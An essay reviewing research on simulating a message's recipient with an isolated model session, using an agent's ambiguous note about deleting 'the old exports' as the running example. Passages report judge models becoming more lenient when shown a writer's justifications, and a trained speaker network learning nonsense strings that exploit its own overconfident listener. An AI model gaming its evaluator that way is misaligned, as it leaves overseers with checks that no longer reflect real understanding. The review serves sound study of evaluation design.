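The real support lead knows some of the agent's reasons, so a simulated lead who doesn't know them may get stuck where the real one wouldn't. Song's reviewers found slightly more errors without the request, but that doesn't justify telling a simulated reader as little as possible.

### Shared, inferable and private reasons

A reason is shared if the recipient already has it or will find it in the message. If the agent writes "The move has worked, so the old exports are safe to delete now", the simulated lead should learn that the move has worked, because the real lead will. The simulated lead should also know the contents of any earlier e-mails between the agent and the real lead.

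A reason is inferable if the recipient could work it out. Suppose everyone got a warning yesterday that the shared drive was nearly full. The lead could then guess that the agent wants to free some space. The simulated lead should get the warning but not the conclusion, because the simulation partly tests whether a reader would draw that conclusion.

Everything else is private, including the rehearsal and the agent's own name for the test copies. The simulated lead should get none of this.

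The agent often can't tell whether a reader could infer a reason, because it has long had the conclusion in its context. When it can't tell, it should treat the reason as private, since a needless rewrite does less harm than an undetected misreading.

An agent can withhold a private reason from a simulated reader to find out whether the recipient needs it. If simulated leads make mistakes because they don't know about the rehearsal, the agent can mention it in the message, where the next simulated lead will read it.

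Timing also matters, especially for actions. If an agent deletes a file and explains why an hour later, the owner first reacts without knowing the reason, so a simulation of that reaction should withhold the explanation.

### What a stated reason does to a judge

Withholding private reasons is useful only if a model that has read them is influenced by them. In the closest experiments, models judge the same answer with and without the reasons its writer gave.

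In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge 180 proposed answers to questions about images. The models could check each answer against the image, and 96 of the answers were wrong. On average, the models rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when they came without an explanation and 29.7% when they came with a plain justification. Step-by-step reasoning and deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect as the plain justification.

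The justifications also made judges reject fewer correct answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. Cai and colleagues therefore used two standard measures to distinguish a more lenient judge from a less accurate one:

d′ = z(W) − z(C)

c = ½ × [z(W) + z(C)]

W is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, and C is the share of correct answers it rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and smaller shares become negative. A judge with a higher d′ is better at telling wrong answers from correct ones, and a judge with a lower c accepts answers more readily. With the average rates above, the justifications lower c from −0.46 to −0.84 but raise d′ only slightly, from 0.54 to 0.61.

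The judges had mostly become easier to satisfy, which is a problem if an agent sends whatever its simulated reader approves. Explanations with nothing specific to the question made them slightly stricter, so the content mattered. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions, rejecting more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Telling judges to be cautious raised the share of wrong answers rejected by 22.7 percentage points for one model and lowered it by a point for another.

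Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, found larger differences between judges. In one test, the judges assessed a small model's answers to 500 factual questions, 23.2% of which were correct. Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of the answers when it saw them alone and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning behind them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell from 43.0% to 18.8% with the reasoning, and its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, apparently because it spotted mistakes in the reasoning. But on questions that combine several facts, its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 78.4% because it wrongly rejected more correct answers. When DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model, had written the reasoning, every judge accepted more answers.

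A capable judge can therefore use a writer's reasons to check whether an answer is true. The reasons are unlikely to help it judge what a message means to somebody else. The agent's reasons for writing "the old exports" are accurate, and they reveal the meaning that the lead has to work out without them. Seeing the reasons could therefore have a larger effect on a simulated reader than it had in these experiments, but neither study tested how a recipient would interpret a message.

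### The objection that a bare reader invents problems

A simulated reader that isn't told the agent's reasons may find things confusing that no real colleague would. Models seem prone to this kind of error. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports "systematic overcorrection" when models judge whether code meets its requirements, and some of their explanations contradicted their verdicts.

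The objection is strongest when the recipient and the drafter have a long history. A lead who did the job last month will understand "Same as last month, please", but a reader who knows nothing about that job won't. This is a reason to give the simulated lead last month's e-mails, which the real lead also has, but not a reason to give it the agent's private notes. The agent should copy the e-mails rather than summarise them, because a summary will probably explain what "the same" means.

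A developer can also measure the simulated reader's false alarm rate by giving it old messages that real leads understood without trouble. If it asks for clarification on 30 out of 100, a request about a new message is only weak evidence that the message is unclear. If it asks about only two, the agent should take a request about a new message seriously.

The question put to the simulated reader matters too, because a model told to look for problems will usually find some. Asking what it would do in response to the message doesn't require it to find any. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) offers some support for asking about results. Three models rated explanations of why a system had denied a request. When they rated whether the reasons were true, they gave at least 84% of the explanations a 4 or a 5 out of 5. A useful explanation, one that would have got the request approved, received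 a higher rating than a useless one only 56% to 62% of the time, which is not much better than chance.

The models also rated whether acting on the explanation would work. On that question, GPT-6 Luna rated the useful explanation higher 97% of the time, Gemma-4-31B 92%, and Qwen3.8-27B only 67%. Ratings of overall quality favored the useful explanation about as often for the first two models and more often for Qwen (84%). We therefore can't credit the improvement to the question about results alone. However, the models gave all their ratings in one answer, so thinking about results may have improved their other ratings.

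### One session reads and another compares

Checking whether a reader has understood a message requires knowing what it was supposed to mean, but telling the simulated reader would defeat the purpose of the simulation. Splitting the work between two sessions solves this. One session plays the reader without being told the intended meaning, and says what it understands and what it would do. The other knows the intended meaning and checks whether the answer matches.

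For the old exports, the prompt for the simulated lead could be:

> You head a company's support team. This week an AI agent is in charge of moving the company's customer database to a new server. Your team uses a shared drive with four folders: "customer-archive" (exported customer records, with a subfolder for each year from 2017 to 2025), "migration-test", "onboarding" and "reply-templates". You can delete anything on the drive. The agent has sent you this message: "The old exports are safe to delete now." Explain in your own words what the message means, and name the folders or files you think it refers to. Then say what you would do next. If you would delete something, list exactly what. If you would ask a question first, write the question. If you would do nothing, say so.

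The folder "migration-test" belongs in the prompt because the real lead can see it on the drive. The prompt lists it with the other folders but doesn't explain what it contains, because nobody has told the lead.

The agent should write down the intended result before it runs the simulation, so that it can't later settle for whatever the simulated leads happened to do. The prompt for the comparison could be:

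> A colleague has received a message about files on a shared drive. The colleague should delete the folder "migration-test" and keep everything else.
>
> Here is what the colleague understood and plans to do: [the simulated lead's answer]
>
> List anything the colleague would wrongly delete or wrongly keep. Then choose one verdict: "match", "asks first", "leaves files behind", "deletes the wrong files" or "cannot tell". Use "cannot tell" if the answer does not identify the files. Do not guess what the colleague meant by a vague phrase, and do not judge how well anybody wrote.

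The comparison doesn't include the original message. If it did, the model might interpret "the old exports" as obviously meaning the test copies and mark a vague answer as correct. Answers that merely repeat the phrase should get the verdict "cannot tell". If every answer is a plain list of folders, a simple program can do the comparison.

Suppose the agent runs the first prompt 20 times, and 14 simulated leads would correctly delete "migration-test", while six would delete the yearly archive by mistake. The agent should hold the message, even though most of the simulated leads got it right.

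### How the rationale gets back in

The split works only if the simulated lead's prompt leaves out the agent's reasons. A summary of the work would reveal them, and so would asking whether it is clear that only the test copies should go.

Other leading questions are harder to spot. A lead who has never heard of the test copies would learn from "Would you delete the test copies or the yearly archive?" that they exist and that the message might be about them. Even "Which of the two sets of exports does this mean?" reveals that there are two sets.

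The lead's profile is harder to check. An agent that writes the profile after the message might describe the lead as "careful with the archive" or "used to temporary files from the move". Both could be true, but the agent has chosen them because they bear on the meaning it has in mind. Liu and colleagues' audience profiles have the same weakness. It is safer to write the profile before the work starts, or to have another session write it from the lead's e-mails and the contents of the shared drive.

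Revision can also give simulated readers information that the real readers won't have. The agent needs to know that six simulated leads would delete the archive so that it can fix the message. But when it sends the new draft for another check, it may add a reply to the complaint: "I've now made clear that I mean the test copies. Is that better?" Or it may leave the message unchanged and add the meaning of "exports" to the next simulated lead's profile. If the same simulated lead reads both drafts, it is no longer reading the message for the first time.

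Each round should therefore use a new session with the original profile and only the new draft. After several rounds, the agent may also have learned to satisfy this particular simulated lead, for example by avoiding the one word that keeps drawing questions. A final check with a profile whose feedback the agent hasn't seen would help catch this.

Some of the rationale has got into the simulated lead's prompt if that prompt would have been different had the agent meant last month's backups instead of this morning's copies. This test covers all these routes.

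### An older method that lets the model do the filtering

*Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) already divided the work into two steps. It introduced SimToM, a method for answering questions about what a character in a story believes. In one example, a woman serving a customer fills a cup with whole milk, and a man swaps it for oat milk when she isn't looking. Asked which milk she thinks the customer got, models often said oat milk. SimToM first has the model list the events the woman knows about. A second prompt then gives the model only those events and asks the question.

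The table shows the percentage of false-belief questions that GPT-3.5 answered correctly in two collections of stories. Each question was about a character who is wrong about the facts and had two possible answers.

| Method | BigToM | ToMi |
|---|---|---|
| Question after the whole story | 41.0 | 67.3 |
| Same, with step-by-step reasoning | 56.3 | 34.0 |
| Filtering and answering in one prompt | 50.8 | 58.8 |
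| SimToM, with two prompts | 70.5 | 81.0 |
| SimToM, with three examples of filtering | 90.5 | 85.5 |
| People filter the story, model answers | 96.0 | 96.0 |

The difference between one prompt and two is the most relevant result. In both cases the model had to work out what the character knew, but only the two-prompt version removed the rest of the story before the question. GPT-4 also improved from 25.5% to 87.8% on ToMi, but only from 89.0% to 92.0% on BigToM, where it had little room to improve.

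*Mind the Perspective* (2026) describes successors to SimToM that keep a timeline of each character's beliefs or hide events repeatedly to handle beliefs about beliefs. *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* (2025) drops the filtering and starts the model's answer with "Let's put ourselves in Sally's shoes", on the grounds that filtering suits only stories in which something changes. In *UniToMBench* (2025), SimToM helped some models on some tasks and not others. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) places the filtered notes before the full story and tells the model to use only the notes. The model can still see the full story, so this version reminds it to ignore information rather than withholding it.

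The most direct challenge comes from *PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026), whose method keeps the whole story and has the model write out what the character does and doesn't know before answering. Its accuracy on false-belief questions was, on average, 7.3 percentage points higher than that of the best rival in each comparison. With GPT-4o, it scored 96.5% on BigToM, against 91.5% for SimToM.

Jeon and Lee trace SimToM's errors to its filter. In 50 questions answered by GPT-3.5, the filter kept events the character didn't know about in 18% of cases and removed events the character knew about in 30%. In one story, Liam is in the front yard while a radish is in a crate, and he leaves before Owen moves it to a bottle. The filter kept only Liam's arrival and departure. The model then answered that Liam would look in the bottle, which it could have found only in the answer choices. The choices in a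 multiple-choice question could likewise reveal the withheld test copies to a simulated lead.

This result seems to favour telling the simulated lead "you don't know about the test copies", which earlier looked like a mistake, but *PICTURE* only beat filtering done by a model. GPT-3.5 got 86.0% and 83.5% with *PICTURE*, compared with 96% on both collections when people did the filtering. Zhang likewise found that a program with a correct record of who had seen what did better than models that filtered scenes for themselves. The story questions are also easier, because once the model knows that Liam missed the move, the crate is the only possible answer. A model told that the lead has never heard of the test copies still has to work out that the lead will think of the yearly archive.

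SimToM also assumes that the story contains everything the character knows. When Wilf and colleagues tried it on 30 questions about real blog posts, the model often had to guess what a person knew or wanted, and sometimes invented it. An agent with little information about the support lead also has to guess what the lead knows or wants, and may invent it.

### Separate reviewers in current tools

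Anthropic's tools for agents now include reviewers that don't share the agent's context, largely to keep its reasoning from influencing them. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a feature that lets a developer write a list of criteria and has a separate grader check the agent's work against it. The grader reports which criteria failed, and the agent tries again. According to Anthropic's *Outcomes*, the grader can't see the agent's reasoning. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* also explains that the grader has a separate context so that this reasoning doesn't influence it.

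This grader is closer to the comparison than to the simulated lead, because its criteria include the expected result. A criterion such as "the lead will understand that only the test copies should go" gives the grader the intended meaning. A developer could still use the grader for the second step, with the simulated lead's answer as the work to check.

In Claude Code, a subagent is the natural choice for simulating the lead. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends asking for "a subagent that does not see our previous discussion" when unbiased analysis matters. The subagent then doesn't see the conversation, but the rationale can still reach it through the task message, which Claude writes. Anthropic's documentation explains that Claude writes this message even when a person picks the subagent by name. A program that inserts the draft into a fixed prompt avoids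 this problem.

Several default settings can also give a simulated reader too much context. Unless somebody turns forking off, Claude can start a fork, which inherits the whole conversation. A developer can stop the general project notes from loading at the start by adding the setting "omitClaudeMd" to a custom subagent's definition. But a custom subagent in a code project also receives a snapshot of recent changes by default, so the simulated lead would see a change labelled "Add test copies of customer tables". A resumed subagent keeps its full history, including any earlier draft it read, so each new draft needs a new subagent.

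Sometimes a reviewer should see everything. Anthropic's *The reviewer* describes a built-in check that rereads Claude's answers, its approved plan and the record of what it ran, and looks for claims that the record contradicts. Such a reviewer could find out whether the test copies are safe to delete, which a simulated lead can't know. But it would be poor at predicting which files the lead would delete, because it has information the lead lacks.

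Course slides from UT Austin contrast asking an agent "Did you miss anything?" in its own session with giving a new session only the changed code. They say the new session's advantage is that it is independent of the earlier choices, and warn that it is not automatically smarter.

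## What remains when the writer and the simulated reader are the same model

A new session removes the drafter's conversation but keeps the same weights, so the agent and its simulated support lead still favour the same words and tend to make the same guesses. In the earlier invented example, this could explain some of the model error, the 20-point gap that remained after isolation.

For instance, when the agent needed a name for some tables it had copied out of a database, its weights made "exports" a likely choice. The simulated lead reads "exports" just after learning that a database is moving. The same association can then lead it to interpret the word as files copied during the move, even though it hasn't been told about the test copies. A real lead knows exports mainly as yearly customer records and doesn't make that association.

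A model simulating a reader can also make errors that don't depend on who wrote the message. Models know more than most people and don't forget what they read a minute ago, so they may understand messages that would confuse a person. An agent can keep its own habits out of the simulation by using another company's model as the reader, but this won't help if every model understands more than a human reader would.

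### A test for shared habits

Suppose that two models, A and B, write messages about the same situations, and that isolated readers built on A and on B then read all of them. Let P(A, B) be the share of B's messages that reader A understands as intended, and so on for the other pairs. The benefit of reading messages from one's own model is then:

same-model advantage
= ½ × [P(A, A) + P(B, B)] − ½ × [P(A, B) + P(B, A)]

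Each model appears once as writer and once as reader on each side of the minus sign, so it doesn't matter if one writes more clearly or reads better than the other.

In an invented example, simulated readers understand 87% of their own model's messages on average and 72% of the other model's. A developer can measure this 15-point same-model advantage without human readers, but only a test with people can show which figure is closer to what real recipients understand. If real recipients understand 65% of the messages, the same-model figure is 22 points too high. Using the other model removes 15 of those points, and the remaining 7 come from something both models share. If real recipients understand 87%, the same-model figure is accurate.

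The closest results come from games with pictures. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which a sender describes one of ten images, and a receiver who sees the same ten in a different order has to pick it out. When the images were flags and OpenAI's GPT-4o played both roles, using plain language and up to 100 words, the receiver picked the right flag 97% of the time.

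When the sender had only one word, the receiver was still right 78% of the time, even though 46% of the words for flags failed the researchers' dictionary check. GPT-4o had made up words such as "blorple" and "ragolay". Even if every ordinary word led to the right flag, at least about half of the invented words must have worked too, whereas guessing would succeed only one time in ten. Some invented words, such as "Surfdog" for a photograph, are easy for anybody to understand, but it is harder to see how a person would interpret "ragolay".

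People were worse than GPT-4o at identifying images from GPT-4o's plain descriptions. Carmeli and colleagues acknowledge that this could be because the sender and receiver are similar, or because GPT-4o is good at the game.

A second game gives weaker evidence. *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of models play a video game in which one player sees a bomb and the other has the manual for defusing it. Models spent more of the game communicating when their partner was a different model than when it was a copy of themselves. No pair of models defused even an entry-level bomb in real time, while nine out of ten human pairs did. So although copies may need fewer words to understand each other, their shorter conversations weren't a sign that they understood each other well.

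The married couples in Savitsky and colleagues' experiment only believed that they understood each other better than strangers did. Two copies of a model may actually understand each other better, so an agent that hands work to another agent on the same model should use that model to simulate the recipient. This benefit doesn't apply when the recipient is a person, such as the support lead.

### Good writers and poor judges

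A model may make different mistakes as a writer and as a reader, even though its weights are the same in both roles. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) compared the two roles in 14 models. In one task, the model either chose between words such as "the" and "a" to complete a German sentence, or judged whether a completed sentence was appropriate. People say "the sun" because there is only one, and "a sun" sounds wrong. The agent faces a similar choice with "the old exports", because "the" is appropriate only if the reader can tell which exports the agent means.

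Many of the models judged the sentences more accurately than they chose the words. For Qwen-3-14B, a small open-weight model, the gap was 56 percentage points. If a model like this wrote a misleading "the", a new session of the same model might well flag it. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer the newest models, chose the right word every time but were 14 and 18 points less accurate when judging.

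In another task, GPT-4o answered questions that rested on a false assumption, like "How old is the current king of France?", and judged whether answers had accepted the assumption. It often made mistakes in both roles on the same questions. On one of two sets of questions, GPT-4o had rejected the false assumption in its own answers in 97% of the cases it judged correctly, but in only 3% of those it misjudged. A check by the same model is least useful when it fails on the items the writer got wrong.

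All these tasks have answers that people had already agreed on, and none asked a model to predict how a particular person would interpret a sentence. Some scores also reflect formatting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got only 5% correct when judging logical conclusions, but the scoring program could read only 5% of its answers.

Asking a model to play a reader changes its predictions, even though its weights stay the same. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B write poems about more than a thousand animals and pairs of animals. They then measured the probability it gave to each word of the same poem under different instructions. The probabilities moved by about 1.9 percentage points on average when the new instruction was another way of asking for the poem, and by about 3.5 points when it presented the poem as something to rate or comment on.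 The difference appeared in all five open-weight models they tested.

The shift was strongest at the beginning of a poem and shrank as the text went on. This is some reason to think a role influences a long message less than a short one. However, Marklová and colleagues had no human readers for comparison, so their study doesn't show whether a model that shifts towards reading also shifts towards how people read.

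### Writing for a single listener

The agent may also adapt to its simulated reader. It rewrites the message each time the simulated lead objects, and may end up with one that works only for this model. *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021) shows how far this can go. In its experiment, a small neural network, the speaker, learned to describe one of three coloured shapes to another network, the listener, and was rewarded when the listener chose the right shape.

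With a vocabulary of 15 tokens, the speaker succeeded in 90% of new games with the listener it had trained with and 80% with a listener it had never met. With a vocabulary of about 51,000 tokens, it succeeded in 94% of new games with its own listener but only 36% with the new one, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. The speaker had found strings of nonsense that happened to make its own listener choose correctly, and only about 1% of the speaker's tokens appeared in ordinary descriptions of the shapes.

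Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the listener's overconfidence. Given nonsense, the listener should have been unsure which shape was meant, but it chose one with near certainty, and the speaker learned to exploit this. To remedy this, they trained the speaker with up to 30 listeners that had learned from different data. These listeners agreed about ordinary descriptions but disagreed about nonsense, so nonsense no longer earned a reward. The speaker then did nearly as well with new listeners as with the ones it had trained with. Randomly switching off parts of a single listener, which takes less computation and also produces varied answers, didn't help.

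An agent that rewrites a message three times is under far less pressure than a network in training, and it starts with ordinary English. But the experiment suggests that 20 answers from one model are a poor substitute for answers from several models, because sessions with the same weights can all be confident about the same odd phrase. Mixed pairs of reviewers also did well in some of Song's comparisons. Models from different companies may still be too similar, though. In Ma and colleagues' study of search terms, they agreed with each other much more than with people.

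*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, a later study by Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), reports more encouraging results. The speaker and listener were both based on Google's Gemma-3-12B, and they played games in which the speaker described the same four images several times. Training favoured the shortest description that let the listener choose correctly. The speaker then played with people. Over the course of a game with photographs, its descriptions became 41% shorter while people's success rose by about 15%. With abstract shapes, which are harder to name, the descriptions became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%.

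Training with a listener from the same model therefore doesn't have to produce a private language. Unlike the networks of Wang and colleagues, Gemma had learned from human text before the games began, and short descriptions leave less room for strange wording. The people also saw the right image after every guess, so by the fourth time they read about "the kite", for example, they knew which picture the speaker meant. The support lead sees "the old exports" only once, with no earlier rounds to learn from.

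### Predicting which messages a model will misread

None of these studies estimates the chance that a particular reader will misread a particular message before anyone sends it. Yang and colleagues do, for readers that are language models. They divide a request into four stages:

intended task → message → reconstructed task → action

A receiver first works out what the message asks for, and then tries to do it. It can fail at either stage. Interpretation risk concerns only the first of these failures:

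risk = P(reconstructed task ≠ intended task | message, intended task, sender's information, receiver)

Two descriptions of the same task count as equal, so the receiver doesn't have to reproduce the sender's wording. In the terms used earlier, the risk is one minus the probability of the intended reading.

The messages came from six collections of factual questions. To find out how a receiver had understood a message, the researchers gave it a multiple-choice test with the intended task, a similar but incorrect task, and "none of these" as options. If the question asked for a particular person, the incorrect option might be to give the category the person belongs to. They repeated the test six times with different wording and shuffled options. In separate sessions, the receiver answered the original question.

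Judging a message by its results can be misleading. In 56.4% of cases, the receiver understood the question but still got the answer wrong. When it misread the question, its answer still passed about a third of the time. A support lead could similarly misunderstand a message and delete the right folder by luck.

All five receivers, each an open-weight model from a different developer, read the same 6,629 questions. Qwen3.6 misread 1.7% of them and Nemotron-3 Nano misread 10.7%. Within each collection, the worst receiver misread between 4 and 13 times as many questions as the best. Part of this gap came from the test, since most of Nemotron's extra errors occurred when the intended task was the last option. When the intended task was in other positions, the worst receiver still misread 3.8 times as many questions overall as the best.

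None of the receivers had private information about the questions, so these differences come from the models themselves. An agent that used Qwen3.6 to stand in for Nemotron and took its readings at face value would expect about one misreading in 60 questions when the real rate was about one in nine, and starting a new session wouldn't correct that estimate.

### A predictor that knows the intention

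Yang and colleagues trained a small network to predict misreadings from the message, the intended task and the receiver's identity. Its AUROC was 0.732, so given one question that a receiver misread and one that it interpreted correctly, the network assigns the misread one a higher risk about 73% of the time. Guessing would do so half the time. The table compares the network with other predictors.

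| Predictor | Knows the intended task | Trained on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge of whether the message is ambiguous | No | – | 0.552 |
| Judge of whether the message matches the intended task | Yes | – | 0.500 |
| Network | Yes | Wrong answers | 0.511 |
| Network, without the receiver's identity | Yes | Misreadings | 0.729 |
| Network, with the receiver's identity | Yes | Misreadings | 0.732 |

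The judge that knew the intended task did no better than chance, the same score a judge would get by approving everything. This looks like the curse of knowledge, and an agent's own session might behave the same way when asked whether a message is clear. But the judge that saw only the message did little better, so hiding the intended task wasn't enough to make a good predictor.

The networks were all given the drafter's intended meaning but differed in their training. A network trained on wrong answers was nearly useless, while the same design trained on actual misreadings did much better. A predictor that has the intended meaning can therefore still make fairly good predictions if it has learned how readers go wrong. The researchers didn't train a version without the intended meaning, so we can't tell whether including it helped or hurt.

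This suggests that isolation is not the whole answer. Few agents have a record of several thousand messages and how support leads understood them, but a predictor trained on such a record might beat any isolated simulation, even if the predictor could see the agent's reasons.

The network's predictions are also only modestly accurate in absolute terms. Only 4.5% of all readings were misreadings, compared with about 13.5% of the readings the network flagged, averaged over different cut-offs, so most of its warnings would be false alarms. Adding the receiver's identity hardly improved the ranking of messages for a given receiver. It mainly made the predicted risks more accurate, because the network learned that some receivers misread more than others.

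### One repair for every reader

In another experiment, the researchers used what they had learned about misreadings to revise messages. They gave a model the original question, the intended task and the features of the wording that seemed most likely to be misread. The model wrote four new versions, and a separate check rejected any that changed the meaning. The system then sent the remaining version with the lowest predicted risk, or the original if its risk was lower.

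Across 1,579 questions and the five receivers, the full method reduced misreadings from 4.16% to 2.31%, a drop of 44%. An ordinary rewrite, without advice about what to fix, reduced them only to 3.85%. Generating four ordinary rewrites and choosing the one with the lowest predicted risk reduced them to 3.47%. Rewriting with advice, but without choosing among several rewrites, reduced them to 2.29%, which is as good as the full method.

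Telling the writer what to fix mattered, while scoring the finished drafts added little. This also supports asking a simulated lead what it would do because, unlike a bare probability, the answer shows the agent what to change.

In 97% of the guided versions, the model simply kept the question and added a line stating the expected output, such as "Give the name of the Italian fashion designer." The added line helped all five receivers, so it hardly mattered which one would read the message. The system normally estimated the receiver's identity from a few earlier responses. When the researchers replaced this estimate with equal probabilities for all five receivers, only 2 of 7,895 message choices changed.

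That number is weaker evidence than it seems, because the system estimated the receiver's identity poorly. After five responses, its best guess was right about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The better evidence is that telling the system the receiver's true identity lowered misreadings only from 2.31% to 2.30%.

Yang and colleagues also prove when such knowledge is worth having. If L(m, r) is the expected loss from sending message m to receiver r, including the cost of a longer message, the value of knowing the receiver is:

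value = (lowest average loss with one message for everyone) − (average of the lowest loss for each receiver)

The value is zero if the same message is best for every receiver, however much the receivers differ in how often they misread it.

Suppose an agent can send a lead either "Same as last month, please" or a longer message that lists every step. A lead who did the job last month misreads either message 1% of the time. A new lead misreads the short one 60% of the time and the long one 1% of the time. If a misreading counts as a loss of 1 and the extra length as a loss of 0.05, the long message has an expected loss of 0.06 with both leads, while the short one has 0.01 with the experienced lead and 0.60 with the new one. If both leads are equally likely, an agent that doesn't know which one will read the message should send the long one, for an average loss of 0.06. An agent that knows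 can send the short message to the experienced lead and the long one to the new lead, for an average of 0.035. Knowing the reader lowers the average loss by 0.025 because the experienced lead no longer gets the long message.

By the same reasoning, an agent should ask about its reader only if the answer could change what it sends. In another experiment, a system that followed this rule asked in 18.2% of cases and lowered misreadings from 3.84% to 3.79%. Even perfect knowledge of the reader would have lowered them only to 3.77%.

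This counts against putting a lot of work into simulating a particular person. "You can delete the test copies in the folder migration-test. Please keep the yearly archive" is safer than "the old exports" for almost any reader, and a fixed rule to name the exact folder would produce most of it. But an agent that doesn't know about the yearly archive might follow the rule and still leave out the second sentence. The receivers in these experiments were also models answering short factual questions, without different memories of a shared drive. Human readers bring such differences to nearly every message at work, so knowing the reader is probably more useful there.

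### Readers that understand too much

The other source of model error is that models predict words too well to match human readers. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) supports this with evidence from reading times. People read predictable words faster. For years, models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting where people would slow down. Since about 2022 this has reversed, and the most capable models now fit human reading times worse.

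Oh and Linzen attribute the difference between models' predictions and human readers' to two kinds of memory. The first is memory of training data. A model can finish "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", which many readers never knew or have forgotten. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, compared with the 15 trillion used to train some models. The second is memory of the text in front of them, which models keep nearly perfectly. Unlike people, they predict the words of a repeated passage almost with certainty.

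Good memory may also keep models from being misled by the start of a sentence. In "The old man the boat", most people read "the old man" as a unit and get stuck, because "man" is the verb and the sentence means that old people crew the boat. Models have only mild difficulty with such sentences, perhaps because they can keep several interpretations open.

A new session doesn't weaken either kind of memory. If an agent names the folder "migration-test" at the start of a two-page report and writes "you can delete those copies" at the end, an isolated simulated lead will easily connect the two, but a real lead may have skimmed the first page an hour ago and forgotten the folder. Slower reading isn't the same as misunderstanding, though, and Oh and Linzen study models of human reading, not message checking.

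Researchers had already found that models read more like people when they see less. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2022), in *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like*, used surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is:

surprisal = −log P(word | preceding text)

One study tested how well a language model's surprisal at each word predicted how long people looked at that word in English and Japanese texts. It then limited how much of the preceding text the model could use, down to a single word at the extreme. With the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, this raised the measure of fit to English readers from 5.6 to 7.4. The gain was only 0.7 for the smallest version of GPT-2, and some still smaller networks gained almost nothing in English.

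Nobody would show a simulated support lead a message one word at a time, and GPT-2 is far behind today's models. Another difference is that Kuribayashi and colleagues withheld part of the text that the human readers had just read, because people don't retain all of it, whereas context isolation withholds things the recipient never saw. A realistic simulated reader may need both kinds of withholding.

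More capable models can be worse stand-ins for people in comprehension tests too. In the study of Norwegian pupils, Balog and Bakken found that larger models moved further from the pupils' results as the models' accuracy approached 98%. A baseline that got only 37.8% of the questions right came closer to the spread of the pupils' scores than any leading model did.

### A simulated reader with a poor memory

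In *KNOWLEDGEGAIN*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) built a simulated reader with a deliberately limited memory and compared it with people. Thirty science and engineering students answered questions about 30 pieces of research. They then read a news article, the original summary or some social media posts about each one, and answered the same questions without looking back. Every question had an "I do not know" option.

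The researchers built their simulator in steps. They began with a model that answered the questions, then gave it personas based on how the students had behaved, such as a cautious reader who remembers only the gist. Next they took the text away, much as Balog and Bakken did, and had the model answer from a short note of what it remembered. They then let it say it didn't know. Finally, they had it give a probability for each answer and let a program draw one at random. The table shows the results in percent.

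| Reader | Correct | Incorrect | Doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 35.2 | 40.7 | 24.1 |
| Model answers directly | 91.6 | 8.4 | 0.0 |
| With personas | 90.2 | 9.8 | 0.0 |
| With limited memory | 77.6 | 22.4 | 0.0 |
| With a "don't know" option | 52.9 | 8.5 | 38.6 |
| With answers drawn by probability | 38.2 | 31.0 | 30.8 |
| Full simulator | 39.1 | 30.5 | 30.4 |

Telling the model what kind of person to play had almost no effect, as with the Norwegian pupils. The limited memory helped more, and allowing for doubt and error helped most. Both are reasons to let a simulated support lead ask a question and to run the simulation many times, as in the earlier prompt.

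The close match in the last rows hides large errors. With answers drawn by probability, predictions that were too high cancelled out those that were too low, so the overall share of correct answers was only 3 points too high even though the average error was still 33 points. Soós and colleagues had also tuned the simulator to these students' answers, so a good overall match was to be expected.

A second study used new readers. The researchers had the simulator choose training examples for a model that writes science news, keeping articles from which simulated readers learned something. People then read articles from this model and from a strong competitor. The researchers measured how much of what a reader didn't know before they knew afterwards:

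normalised gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

The gain was 0.777 for the new model and 0.719 for its competitor, but the two were too close to tell apart in the pointwise difference between the scores before and after. The simulator, which had been made less clever, correctly predicted a larger gain for the new model, but its predicted gains of 0.378 and 0.330 were only about half of people's actual gains.

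The simulator's topic-by-topic predictions were only weakly related to what people learned, and Soós and colleagues recommend using it to sort large numbers of articles, not to replace human readers. An agent writing one message to one support lead needs a prediction for that individual case, the kind this simulator made least well.

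## Checking simulated readers against real ones

We can test a simulated reader by having a model write a text and predict how people will react to it, then showing the text to real people. Feroz and Kunst (2026) did this in *Can AI Debias the News?* with opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025, rewrote ten headlines to make them seem less biased to conservatives, then simulated conservatives reading them.

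### Simulated readers who noticed more than people did

In the first experiment, o3-mini could only replace emotive words with milder ones. In a headline about Donald Trump and the Civil Rights Act, for example, "attack" became "criticism" and "license" became "permission". Each of 176 Republicans read all ten headlines, some in their original wording and some rewritten. Each participant had a simulated counterpart with the same age, gender, race, attitudes and familiarity with the topics. Each counterpart ran in a separate call to the model, with no information about the rewriting.

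In the second experiment, o3-mini could rephrase whole sentences, so that a policy was now "viewed as permitting discrimination". The participants were 176 conservatives and 172 liberals. The table shows how much the rewriting changed conservatives' ratings, in points on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Milder words, people | Milder words, simulated | Rephrased, people | Rephrased, simulated |
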